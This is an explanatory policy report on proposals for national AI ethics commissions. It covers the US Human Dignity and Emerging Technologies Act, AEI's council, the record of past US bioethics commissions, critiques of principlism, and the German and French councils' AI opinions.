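# Should national ethics commissions, modelled on bioethics councils, advise governments on frontier AI?

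## What would a national ethics commission for AI be, and who wants one?

A national ethics commission is a publicly appointed group of experts and lay people that advises a government or parliament on moral questions and has no power to make rules. The best-known examples deal with medicine and the life sciences and are called bioethics commissions. The United States has had a series of them since the 1970s, and Germany and France have national ethics councils. Since 2023, some American scholars and legislators have argued that artificial intelligence needs a similar body. Most of them are concerned with AI in general, but the question is most pressing for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them, because a few private companies largely decide how those models develop.

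Commissions vary in design. A president may pick every member or share the choice with party leaders in the legislature. The members may be philosophers, theologians, lawyers, doctors and scientists, sometimes joined by people with no professional connection to the subject. A standing commission moves from topic to topic, while an ad hoc panel dissolves after one report. Some commissions have a right to information from government departments, and others must rely on what witnesses volunteer. They may write for a president, a legislature or the public.

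A technical regulator, by contrast, is an agency with expert staff and legal power to demand information, set rules or block a product. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that US senators were negotiating over a blocking power of this kind in September 2026. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, usually without power to make rules.

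### Mills's argument and the council at the American Enterprise Institute

M. Anthony Mills directs the technology programme at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. In November 2023 he called for a presidential council on AI ethics in *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for The New Atlantis. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI the month before, and Mills thought it showed a habit, common to both parties, of choosing regulatory tools before asking what they were for.

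Mills accepted that regulation has a place, but he thought its moral vocabulary was limited to questions about means, such as whether a product is safe to deploy and fair in its effects. AI research, as he described it, rests on unsettled questions about ends. One is whether developers should try to build machines that simulate people and might one day replace them, or tools that automate separate tasks and so add to what people can do. Another is whether artificial general intelligence is worth attempting at all. He thought the federal bureaucracy was the wrong venue for such questions and proposed that the White House set up a council to address them.

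Mills's model was the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush created in 2001 with Leon Kass, a pioneer of bioethics, as chairman. Mills admired it for asking whether goals were worthy as well as how to reach them, and for publishing its members' disagreements. The AI version would bring together AI practitioners and experts in computer science, mathematics, logic, statistics, philosophy, psychology and the social sciences. It would give policymakers usable advice but would not regulate anyone.

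The choice between replacing people and assisting them bears directly on frontier AI, since leading developers openly aim to build general intelligence. Mills said much less about catastrophic risk. He mentioned fears about human survival in passing and called scenarios of technological apocalypse outlandish, so his council's agenda barely included the dangers that safety institutes study.

Mills expected two complaints. Critics had called Bush's council too powerful, a way of imposing religious views under the cover of expertise. He guessed that critics of an AI council would mostly call it too weak, because they would want firmer federal action. He took these complaints as a sign of the tensions that a council could help the country think through. But this doesn't answer the second complaint, because a council may have no influence even if people disagree about whether it has too much or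 too little. The argument also shows less about regulators than Mills suggests, because a legislature that tells an agency which harms to prevent has already made a choice about ends and can debate that choice in the open. The argument establishes only the narrower point that no federal body has the standing job of asking what AI is for.

The White House did not take up the idea, and Mills built a private version. AEI launched its Council on AI Ethics on 23 February 2026 with Mills at its head. He said at the launch that the council would welcome dissent and would not try to manufacture consensus (Gervasini, 2026, *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity*). He wanted it to reach business leaders, parents and teachers as well as lawmakers. Nita Farahany, a Duke University law professor and council member, thought policymakers were neglecting questions such as whether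 human intellect is eroding while AI models grow more capable.

The council's 19 members include an air force officer, a computer scientist, several theologians and the editor of the journal that published Mills's essay. Seven hold posts at Catholic universities, and none is listed as affiliated with a company that builds frontier models. Boyd wrote the council's founding document, *Off-Loading Ourselves*, which starts from the unease people feel when they meet a technology that imitates them and in some ways surpasses them. Boyd argues that other AI councils mostly ask what to do about AI, and that people would do better to ask first who they are and who they hope to become.

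Nancy Berlinger of the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, reviewed the document in the center's *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*. She had commented on a draft at Boyd's invitation. She found the document useful and free of jargon. Each of the document's six sections poses a question about what people lose when they hand memory, agency, care or love over to machines. She also lists five presuppositions that the members share, including the importance of habits in moral life and opposition to "expressly transhuman or posthuman ideologies". So although the council welcomes dissent, it began by ruling out one family of answers to its central question. A private group may do that, but a public commission would have to explain why people who hold the excluded view should pay for it.

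### The Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act

The public version came from Congress. In a September 2025 statement, *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, listed reviving bioethics in federal policy as one of five aims for AI legislation. Another was preventing a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation. On 23 July 2026, he and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat and clergyman, introduced S. 5130, the *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*. In the committee's announcement, *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*, Cruz emphasized staying true to national values while leading the world in technology, whereas Warnock emphasized AI's "problems and perils".

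The *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* would create a United States Commission on Human Dignity. Section 3 places it in the legislative branch, where a President could not abolish it by executive order. Under section 4, it would advise the whole federal government, including Congress, on the ethical and policy dimensions of emerging technologies. It would also have to consider geopolitics, particularly foreign states whose use of technology threatens human dignity.

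Under Section 5, the commission would have 17 members serving five-year terms. Members could lose their seats only for cause, not for an unwelcome opinion. All must have demonstrated expertise and integrity in philosophy, ethics, civil rights, religion, social science, science, technology, medicine or law. Unlike the usual mix of experts and lay people, this commission would reserve no seats for lay people, though affected members of the public would testify at hearings. The commissioners would elect their own chairman for a two-year term.

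Section 6 gives the commission a more specific mission than the sponsors' talk of a forum might suggest. It must "defend the inherent dignity of the human person", and the bill defines a person as a unique being with a body, rational and moral by nature, whose dignity does not depend on what he or she can do. The commission must also cultivate humility about technological mastery over human nature. Mills wanted a council that would argue about what human beings are and what they should aim at. Congress would settle part of that argument in advance, and a commissioner who doubted the definition would still have a duty to defend it.

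The commission would hold hearings, issue statements of principle, monitor federal science programmes and regulatory proposals, and report yearly to the President and two congressional committees. Individual members could add dissents to the yearly report. The commission could also issue reports on particular subjects, but the text does not provide for dissents to these.

Section 7 gives the commission few powers. Federal agencies must provide information when the chairman or a majority of the commission requests it. The commission may not issue regulations, compel action, enforce law or otherwise regulate any private person. For frontier AI, this limit matters more than any other clause, because private companies hold much of what a commission would want to know about the newest models. The commission could learn what federal agencies already know and invite developers to testify, but the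 developers could decline.

Section 8 authorises $2 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2031, or $10 million in all, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Section 9 ends the commission on 1 October 2032. The last authorised budget year ends on 30 September 2031, so the commission would have no authorised funds for its final twelve months unless Congress acted again. In the Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary of the act, the sponsors say the end date gives Congress a chance to reconsider whether the commission is useful. The commission would be long-lived and would move from topic to topic, as a standing commission does, but it would not be permanent.

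The commission would also not be specific to frontier AI. The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute and never singles out the most capable models. It lists AI alongside robotics, biotechnologies, neurotechnologies and emerging clinical technologies, and section 6 requires an inquiry into the "bioethical implications" of these subjects. The commissioners would have to decide whether that phrase covers, say, a model that escapes its developer's control. The broader wording of section 4 would give them grounds to decide that it does.

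### Who would hold the majority

The sponsors call the commission bipartisan. Julian Jonker, who teaches legal studies and business ethics at the Wharton School, told States Newsroom that it could still end up "fairly partisan" because one party controlled all the branches of government at the time (*Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete*, 2026).

The President appoints five of the 17 members. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House each appoint four, including two recommended by the minority leader of their chamber. The chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House science committee appoint the remaining four, one each.

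| Who chooses | President's party | Other party |
|---|---|---|
| President | 5 | 0 |
| Party leaders in the Senate | 2 | 2 |
| Party leaders in the House | 2 | 2 |
| Chairs and ranking members of the two committees | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 6 |

The President's party chooses eleven members and the other party six, regardless of who controls Congress. Each party has one leader in each chamber and one senior member on each committee, whether in the majority or the minority, and together they always choose six members for their party. The President chooses the other five. Jonker's worry about this lean is sound, but the cause he gives is not quite right, because the lean comes from the presidency.

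Nine members make a quorum, so the eleven could meet and do business without the other six, who are too few to meet alone. The commission would need any of the six to proceed only if three or more of the eleven stayed away. The eleven could also elect the chairman, who is chosen by majority vote and can call meetings and request information from agencies.

If the bill became law around the turn of the year, appointments would be due in mid-2027 and members' five-year terms would end in mid-2032, a few months before the commission closed. One set of members would therefore serve for nearly the commission's entire existence. A President who took office in January 2029 could fill only vacancies, so the eleven members might spend most of their terms advising a White House held by the other party.

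There are some reasons to worry less. The table counts the people who choose the commissioners, and the bill does not require any commissioner to belong to a party. Commissioners are also protected from dismissal, so they are free to disappoint whoever picked them. The six in the minority could publish dissents in every annual report. Since the commission can only persuade, a report that split eleven to six according to who appointed the members would persuade few people who did not already agree with it. The majority would therefore have a reason to seek wider support, though no rule would require it to.

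### Reactions to the bill

Bioethicists were the most supportive of the bill. The Center for Bioethics and Culture (2026) welcomed it as a source of expert recommendations for Congress. Vardit Ravitsky, president of the Hastings Center, told States Newsroom that she was "fully in favor" because working out the principles before a technology spreads gives regulators and courts something to guide them. She had medical cases in mind, such as what doctors should disclose to patients when AI is used in their care, and what to do about people who use chatbots as therapists.

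Ravitsky also wanted AI developers and other people from the private sector on the commission, because members need some understanding of the technology. Under the bill, expertise in technology qualifies a person for a seat, but no seat is reserved for a developer. Conflict of interest is a harder problem. The commission would have to adopt a policy on disclosure and recusal, and an employee of a frontier AI company has a stake in almost anything the commission might say about frontier AI. Strict recusal would bar that member from discussing the subject they were appointed to advise on. Academics or former employees would be easier to accommodate, but their knowledge would quickly go out of date.

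Jonker also objected to the commission's scope. He praised its attention to several technologies, but thought the focus on bioethics left out what most Americans worry about: lost jobs, deepfakes, online bots, and the environmental and economic effects of data centres. The commission could interpret "human dignity" broadly enough to cover some of these, but would not have to. A separate bipartisan bill would set up a commission on AI and the economy (MeriTalk, 2026), so Congress may be dividing the subject between panels. Jonker's list does not include dangers specific to frontier models.

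Wesley J. Smith, a conservative writer on bioethics at the Discovery Institute, raised a more basic doubt in *New Bill Proposes to Establish a “Commission on Human Dignity”*, for National Review. Americans disagree deeply about what human dignity is and whether everyone has it. Smith imagined a commission with room for both the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer and the Catholic bioethicist Charles Camosy. He asked how members with views that far apart could ever agree, and what the commission's conclusions would be worth if it did not represent such a range of views.

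Smith's dilemma matters only if a commission has to agree to be useful, and Mills denies that it does. He thinks a clear account of the disagreement itself helps lawmakers, and the bill's provision for dissents fits that view. But the mission clause includes a duty to defend dignity "without regard to capability", which is hard to square with Singer's view that moral standing depends on capacities such as the capacity to suffer. If Singer sat on the commission, he would have to argue against its charter. The text therefore leans towards an unrepresentative commission before anyone has been appointed. Smith read the clause as a defence of human equality and exceptionalism, and welcomed it.

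He doubted that the advice would ever become policy if it offended powerful interests, because money has the most influence in American politics. He still supported the bill, hoping that public hearings would draw press attention and start a debate that might reduce the worst threats.

The bill has made little progress since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day he introduced it. The committee's *Executive Session 24* (2026) does not list it on the agenda for the 5 August meeting, which took up several measures on children and AI. *Executive Session 25* (2026), the agenda for 16 September, also omits it but includes two bills with later numbers. By early December there was no sign that the committee had acted on it. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

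## What did the US bioethics commissions achieve, and does their method suit AI?

The American commissions that Mills and the Senate sponsors want to imitate have an uneven record. Two of them helped settle when scientists may experiment on people and when a person is legally dead. Another is remembered largely for a dispute over cloning, and one that Congress set up in the 1980s never published a report.

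### The Belmont Report and the rules on research

In 1972, newspapers revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing syphilis in several hundred Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, and had kept them from getting penicillin. Congress responded in July 1974 with the National Research Act, which created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Its eleven members were five scientists, three lawyers, two ethicists and one person from public affairs. They had to identify ethical principles for research on people and recommend rules based on those principles.

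The commission published its first report, on research involving fetuses, in May 1975, and by July its recommendations were federal regulations. *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), a review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes the speed to a clause in the 1974 act. The clause gave the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare 180 days to either accept the commission's recommendations or publish reasons for rejecting them. The commission also had a standing that officials lacked. The department had caused an uproar when it proposed similar rules on fetal research in 1973 and 1974, but all sides approved when the commission recommended much the same thing.

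Its best-known work took longer to become law. The Belmont Report, which the commission completed in 1978, sets out three principles, each with a practical requirement. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits, and justice requires them to choose subjects fairly. In January 1981 the department, by then renamed Health and Human Services, issued revised regulations under which local review boards check that proposed studies meet all three requirements. The President's Commission, the next major federal bioethics body, recommended the same year that every federal agency adopt a single set of rules. The agencies took ten years to agree on one, which they published in 1991 as the Common Rule, seventeen years after the original act.

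Other reports had less effect. The department largely ignored the commission's work on psychosurgery. The department also proposed rules to protect people in mental institutions but never finished them, because the commission had closed in 1978 and nobody was left to insist that the department fulfil its duty to respond.

On the commission's recommendation, the department also created a standing Ethics Advisory Board in 1978, and federal regulations required the board to review any research on in vitro fertilisation before the government could fund it. The government disbanded the board in 1980, partly because policymakers confused its job with that of the President's Commission, but left the requirement in place. When a rule makes research wait for a commission's review, closing the commission has the effect of a ban, and in this case federal funding became impossible. The National Institutes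 of Health estimated that scientists held back more than 100 grant applications between 1980 and 1987.

### "Defining Death" and the state laws

Ventilators could keep a person's heart beating after the brain had stopped working. In 1970 Kansas passed a law that recognised death by the loss of brain function. Other states followed with differently worded laws, so a person could in principle be legally dead in one state and alive in another. Congress created the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine in 1978 and required it to study the definition of death, among other topics.

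The commission first met in January 1980. It worked with the American Medical Association, the American Bar Association and the Uniform Law Commissioners, who draft model statutes for the states, on a statutory definition of death that all of them could support. Under this definition, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. *Defining Death*, the commission's July 1981 report, urged every state to adopt the wording. Most states later enacted it or something close to it. In New Jersey, a state bioethics commission studied the question again before the legislature passed its own act in 1991.

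This worked without requiring action from any federal agency. Legislators received a short text, with reasons, that doctors and lawyers had already accepted. The commission's 1983 report on life-sustaining treatment spread in a similar way. The commissioners chose that subject themselves, and some initially believed that doctors must never withdraw such treatment but changed their minds as they worked through the cases. The Office of Technology Assessment judged it probably the most influential of the commission's reports, because courts and legislatures repeatedly consulted it. The report on access to health care, which was a question about money as much as morals, had less influence.

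### Cloning and abortion

The President's Council on Bioethics, Mills's model, took on a harder subject, human cloning. In its 2002 report, as Mills recounts in The New Atlantis, the members unanimously opposed cloning to produce children and wanted a permanent federal ban. Ten members also opposed cloning embryos for medical research and proposed a four-year moratorium on it, while seven were in favour of it. Congress enacted neither measure. The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning in 2003, but the Senate could not agree on whether to include research, so the ban on cloning to produce children failed even though almost everyone wanted it.

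In February 2004 the White House chose not to keep Elizabeth Blackburn on the council. She was a cell biologist who had supported research cloning, and she later won a Nobel Prize. Blackburn and many other scientists accused the administration of selecting members for their politics, which Kass denied. The charge was damaging even if he was right, because a body that can only persuade needs outsiders to believe that its members might have reached a different conclusion. Barack Obama's administration thought the council's lack of interest in consensus was impractical. It closed the council in 2009 and set up its own commission.

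The Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee did far worse. Congress created it in May 1985 within the legislative branch, under a board of twelve members of Congress divided equally between the parties and the chambers. Party leaders took almost a year to appoint the board, and the board took another two and a half years to appoint the committee's 14 members. The committee first met in September 1988, less than a week before its authority was due to expire. After an extension it met once more, in February 1989. Senators on the board who opposed abortion then deadlocked with those who supported abortion rights over the choice of a chairman. The committee could hardly have avoided the issue of abortion, because fetal research was one of its three required topics. Congress cut the budget and withheld spending until the committee was complete. The committee expired in September 1989 with two staff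 members, having produced no reports.

The 1985 design is the closest precedent for the legislative-branch commission in the U.S. Senate bill. The bill avoids the worst feature of that design, which required an evenly split board of politicians to agree on the members and the chairman. But Congress would still control the commission's funding, and party leaders could be slow to choose members.

### What the evaluations found

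The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that successful commissions had enough money and staff, freedom from political interference, some control over their own agendas, open proceedings, and varied members who were mostly not ideologues. It put funding first. In 1993 it estimated that a commission with a fixed term, 15 members and a staff of 12 would cost $1.92 million a year. The Senate bill authorises only slightly more, although prices have more than doubled since.

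It also rated panels convened for one topic as the worst option, since each had to learn how to deliberate and then dissolved, losing any trust it had earned. It recommended a standing body to review controversial kinds of research and a fixed-term commission for broader questions, because a permanent commission might outlive its purpose. Openness proved less essential than the general advice implies. New York's state task force on bioethics, which avoided the subject of abortion, held closed meetings, and the state enacted all of its recommendations in some form.

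The Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, reviewed the same history in *Society's Choices* (1995). Its committee added that a commission's mandate affects its apparent success, and that the National Commission might have achieved much less without the duty to respond. The committee noted that gross abuse of research subjects seemed to have declined after the National Commission's reports, but did not say that the reports were the cause.

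Both evaluations relied on the judgement of people close to the commissions. The National Academies committee noted that the earlier review had measured success partly by the prevailing opinion among its participants and advisers, who included veterans of past commissions. The other measure, whether recommendations stimulated legislation, is more reliable, but it does not show whether the laws would have passed anyway. For example, some states had already changed their definition of death, so it is safer to credit the commission with helping to make the laws alike than with the idea of redefining death.

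No presidential bioethics commission has sat since Obama's closed in 2017. In a letter to the White House, the National Academies (2022) asked for one to be restored. The attached white paper by Wolf, Charo and colleagues, *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, listed AI among the topics that no earlier commission had covered. It was referring to AI in medicine and public health, where algorithms trained on unrepresentative data can entrench racial bias and regulators struggle to check software that changes as people use it. Neither document asked for a commission on AI in general, and the list did not include general-purpose models.

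### Mittelstadt's case against borrowing from medicine

The Belmont Report is an early example of principlism, the method of working out what a few general principles require in a particular case. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp, who helped write the report, and James Childress gave the method its standard form in 1979, with four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm, and justice. People working on AI ethics borrowed the method. In 2019, for example, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed the principles of respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability" (roughly, that people can find out how a system reaches its results).

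Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought that borrowing from bioethics would disappoint. By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had issued statements of principle for AI. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that medicine could make use of such principles because it had four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors share the aim of protecting their patients' health and owe them a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in their interest. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders. Public and private interests therefore compete in AI development, while in medicine people can often work together to balance them.

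Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code of ethics in 1847, and the profession has revised its standards after scandals and as social values changed. AI developers come from many backgrounds and have no comparable account of what a good developer does. They may never meet the people their systems harm, and often no one person understands the whole system.

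Principles are also harder to put into practice in AI than in medicine. Hospitals have review committees and past cases to draw on, and doctors rarely reason directly from the principles. In AI, a word like "fairness" has several defensible meanings that lead to different designs. Agreement on the word doesn't justify any one of them, so developers have to argue for each step from principle to technical requirement. Mittelstadt gives "human dignity" as another example of a phrase too vague to guide action, which is a problem for a bill that would build a commission around it.

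Finally, a negligent doctor may be sued or lose the right to practise, whereas software engineers in most countries need no licence and can keep working even if a professional society expels them. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that the mere existence of a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical conduct. A code helps only when an organisation builds it into its culture and enforces it.

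This account only partly fits frontier AI. A few companies build the leading models, so anyone setting professional standards would have fewer organisations to reach than in the scattered field Mittelstadt described. But general-purpose models are used in almost every kind of work, which makes it even harder to name a single group whose interests should come first.

### Replies

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher then at Oxford, drew a more hopeful lesson from the same comparison, although she was not answering Mittelstadt. In *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*, she argued that medicine lacked much of this apparatus until quite recently. Before the 1970s, hardly any hospital had an ethics committee, and doctors mostly decided for themselves what "do no harm" meant. Scandals and new machines forced medicine to change, and she thought digital technology had reached a similar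 point. She wanted every technology company to have an ethics committee that could block grossly unethical projects and whose members' jobs did not depend on pleasing management. Publicly funded committees would oversee the company committees and take the hardest cases.

Her history weakens the idea that medicine's advantages are unique to medicine, but her remedy depends on the things Mittelstadt worried were missing. She says that medical codes are enforceable because doctors can lose their licences. She recommends licences for computer scientists and fiduciary duties for companies that handle personal data, both of which would require legislation.

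Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI governance, has defended principles on other grounds. She accepts that they are hard to turn into rules and cannot govern AI alone, but argues that they also shape a profession's culture. Medical students hear "do no harm" repeatedly even though it gives them no instructions, and the principle of patient autonomy helped to displace the attitude that the doctor knows best. Developers who have absorbed a principle are more likely to follow the spirit of a regulation instead of doing the minimum. She therefore wants rules to enforce standards and principles to make people willing to keep them. This is plausible, but such a culture has to survive commercial pressure, and Mittelstadt's evidence on codes suggests that it usually needs enforcement to do so.

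Recent writers divide along similar lines. Emanuele Ratti, in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), agrees with Mittelstadt that AI development doesn't resemble the medical profession, but denies that principlism depends on the resemblance. Beauchamp and Childress thought their principles held for everyone, so the principles can apply to AI even though engineers aren't doctors. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes a framework for AI that behaves like a person, treats the complaint about vagueness as a reason to narrow each principle until it yields definite requirements in a given setting. On the other side, *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out that software practitioners generally know the principles but still struggle to apply them, partly because the principles conflict. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) links AI principlism to the idea that AI is a separate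 moral domain that needs entirely new principles. A national commission on AI could easily adopt that idea and neglect the standards that medicine or policing already has.

### Whether the objection reaches a commission

Mittelstadt claims that principles alone cannot govern developers. The evidence on codes of ethics supports him, and Véliz and Seger both accept that developers need law as well. But he does not argue that a commission cannot usefully advise a government, and this doesn't follow from his claim.

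The four things he lists are conditions for developers to act well on general principles. A commission addresses legislators and officials, who can impose duties even on people who share no aims with the public and have no professional tradition. That is roughly what happened in the 1970s. Tuskegee's researchers ran their study despite belonging to a profession with centuries of ethical codes. The National Commission's principles changed research once the government put them into regulations and required review boards to apply them. The lack of accountability in AI could even be a reason to have a commission, if the commission told Congress what form accountability should take.

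The commissions also relied less on principlism than the Belmont Report's fame suggests. They mostly started from particular problems, such as a patient on a ventilator, and worked towards recommendations that people with different moral theories could accept. Mittelstadt himself recommends building up standards from cases and says people should welcome deep disagreement about ethics. A commission could do both, provided companies let it see real cases.

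His argument does count against a commission that publishes only abstract principles. If its members agreed only that frontier AI must respect dignity, they would leave the difficult work to the companies, as the 84 statements did. They would need to give legislators something they could use, such as a view on whether a developer should have to tell the public about a dangerous capability before releasing a model, and who should bear the losses if it does not.

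The history raises more serious doubts than the philosophy. The Belmont principles were widely adopted largely because the government paid for the research and could attach conditions to the money. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so Congress or the states would need to pass new laws before similar advice could bind anyone. "Defining Death" shows that legislatures will pass such laws, but it dealt with a narrow question, and the professions had already agreed on a text. AI developers have no such agreement on how much risk is acceptable or whether to build machines that could replace people. Time is also short, because a frontier model can be out of date within months. The National Commission took less than a year to turn one urgent question into regulations, but the government-wide rule took seventeen years.

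## What have national ethics councils done about AI so far?

Some European countries already have the kind of body that the American sponsors want. Germany assigned AI to its existing bioethics council, and France created a separate committee for digital technology. Both bodies published long reports in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made the subject urgent. Enough time has passed to check how well their members understood the technology and whether their governments listened.

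### Germany's test of authorship

The German Ethics Council exists under a 2007 act of parliament, so no minister can close it by decree. The President of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, appoints the council's 26 members for four-year terms. The Bundestag and the federal government each propose half of them. Nobody may serve while sitting in a parliament or a government.

In October 2020 the President of the Bundestag asked the German Ethics Council to study the ethics of relations between humans and machines. The Council published *Mensch und Maschine* on 20 March 2023, twenty-nine months after the request and six days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It later published an English summary, *Humans and Machines* (2023).

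The Council judges any use of AI by whether it expands or diminishes human authorship and the conditions for responsible action. People are authors when they bring things about on purpose, for reasons they have weighed, and can answer for the result. The Council holds that machines have no intentions and so cannot be responsible for anything. People who hand a task to a machine remain responsible, but their skills and options may grow or shrink. The same use of AI can affect people differently. Software that helps a welfare office decide claims may save officials time while subjecting the claimant to a "decision" that nobody can explain.

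Medicine shows how the test works in practice. Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for tumours in scans. Earlier detection gives patients more treatments to choose from, and doctors spend less time on routine work. But doctors may trust the output too readily, which the Council calls automation bias, or lose the ability to read scans themselves. The Council therefore wants software that prompts doctors to check its suggestions, and training that maintains their skills. If careful studies show that an AI tool works better than conventional treatment, the Council says all the patients concerned should have access to it. It opposes replacing doctors completely, even where staff are scarce, because patients in complicated situations need a person who is responsible for their care.

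When the German Ethics Council (2023) announced its report, its chair, Alena Buyx, said, "AI must not be used to replace people." The council was more careful in the report itself, accepting that machines may take over particular tasks and asking for stricter checks as they take over more. Its members disagreed about software that monitors pupils' attention in class. Some would allow it if studies proved that it helped children learn and it did not intrude too far on their privacy, while others wanted schools to ban it.

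Among official documents on AI, this one comes close to what Mills asked for because it starts with an account of what human beings are. The Council distinguishes narrow AI, which performs specific tasks in one domain, from broad AI, which works across many domains, and treats the difference as a matter of degree. In its view, strong AI would differ in kind because it would have mental states, insight and emotions, which even a perfect simulation of human thought would lack. The Council doubts that machines could ever have these, since human reason depends on having a body and living among other people.

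By this definition, a model could outperform people at every measurable task and still not be strong AI. Frontier models fall under broad AI. The Council's distinction gives a government little help in deciding what to do as these models improve, because a model doesn't need emotions to find a flaw in a bank's software or replace a department of analysts.

It is hard to trace any German law to the report, partly because the Council chose not to concentrate on the law and the most important rules for AI companies were being negotiated in Brussels. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a later Council opinion on frontier AI. In June 2026 the Council did enter a related dispute by opposing a general ban on social media for minors. Atlantico's *Majorité numérique : Berlin brise le consensus voulu par Macron* (2026) presented this as a blow to the French president, who was campaigning for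 such limits abroad. The Council can evidently take an unwelcome position on a live political question.

### France's pilot committee

In December 2019 the French prime minister had a pilot committee on digital ethics, the CNPEN, set up under the national bioethics committee. Its job from the start was to prepare the way for a permanent body, according to *Regards croisés sur deux années de réflexion du CNPEN* by Germain, Kirchner and Tessier. It had 27 members from different fields (CNPEN, *Synthèse des contributions*, 2022) and produced nine opinions, some jointly with the bioethics committee.

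The committee adopted an opinion on chatbots on 15 September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Its members asked how designers, manufacturers, users and politicians should share responsibility for what a chatbot does, including its long-term effects.

On 20 February 2023 the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked the CNPEN for an opinion on generative AI. The committee adopted *Systèmes d’intelligence artificielle générative* (2023) on 30 June, a little over four months later. It could move faster than the German Council partly because it had already done the groundwork on chatbots and partly because it dealt mainly with language models. It left out the economic effects, although it expected jobs to change greatly.

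The opinion contains ten recommendations on design and research and twelve on governance. The most important for frontier AI concerned the European Union's AI Act, then a draft. The committee wanted the Act to treat foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, as high-risk systems once a company puts them on the market. Publishing a model openly under a non-commercial licence would not count as marketing it, but the developers would still have to be transparent and evaluate the model. Companies that supply the models and companies that build applications with them would both be legally liable.

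The committee also asked for a legal duty to watermark generated text with hidden statistical patterns that let software recognise it. It wanted caution over the speed of adoption, studies of the effects on pupils before schools introduced the technology, a measure of environmental impact, and a national centre for research and training in AI ethics. It also called for a supervisory agency, so its members did not think ethical advice would be enough. It wanted developers to study a foundation model's unexpected behaviour before releasing it, possibly by having an independent team try to make it misbehave, and to publish the results with the model.

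These are specific proposals that a legislator could use, unlike the abstract principles that Mittelstadt criticised. Their influence is harder to establish. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-detectable form and places duties on the makers of general-purpose models. But the European Parliament had voted for rules on foundation models in June 2023, before the committee adopted its opinion later that month. The committee had also recommended classifying these models as high-risk, whereas the Act put them in a separate category. In November 2023 the French government joined Germany and Italy in arguing that codes of conduct should govern foundation models, a much lighter approach than its own ethics committee had advised.

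The committee had little inside information. It heard seven people, including two from Google and one from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, but nobody from OpenAI, whose product had prompted the request. It noted that OpenAI had not officially disclosed the size of GPT-4 and had never explicitly explained why it released ChatGPT to the public. The committee offered its own explanation, citing the ambitions of the company's leaders and the usefulness of free feedback from users.

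### The permanent committee

A decree of 23 May 2024 created the successor, the national consultative committee for digital ethics, or CCNEN. The President of the Republic, ministers, various public institutions, universities and recognised foundations may consult it, and it can also choose its own subjects. *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), the CCNE du Numérique's announcement, called the decree a decisive step.

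The government then took nine months to name a president. According to the CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025), Emmanuel Macron chose Kirchner, a computer scientist who had led the pilot. The twenty other members joined in September 2025, more than fifteen months after the decree. Frontier developers released several generations of models before France's permanent committee had all its members. Appointments to the American committee of the 1980s were similarly slow.

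The CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) lists who proposed each member. Ministers proposed seven of the twenty, and most of the others came from courts, scientific academies, research institutes and public bodies. Six members had served on the pilot, and all twenty are unpaid. The two civil society seats went to a judge and the public affairs director of a mutual insurer for hospital staff. No member is listed as working for a company that builds frontier models. The committee is therefore expert and fairly independent of industry, but it has hardly any lay members in the ordinary sense.

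The CCNEN has since published two texts with the bioethics committee, the CCNE. *Les jeunes face aux réseaux sociaux numériques*, a declaration of 23 February 2026, calls for protective default settings for young people and says that designers alone should bear this responsibility, not users or parents. In a few lines, it extends its criticism of addictive design to generative AI and AI companions.

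The CCNE and CCNEN's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026) presents a fuller opinion, dated 7 April, on devices that read or alter brain activity. The two committees want a ban on invasive devices outside medicine and strict protection for brain data. They also ask legislators to consider the subject at the next revision of France's bioethics law. These revisions regularly require parliament to consider the bioethics committee's subject, but the digital committee has no comparable process for AI.

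On 20 February 2026, three days before the declaration on social networks, the AI minister asked a different body, the Council on AI and Digital Technology (CIANum), to form a commission on the vulnerabilities that generative AI creates. The government had set up CIANum in 2025. The Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique, a government department, describes it as an independent body that advises the government and informs public debate, a description that would nearly fit the ethics committee too.

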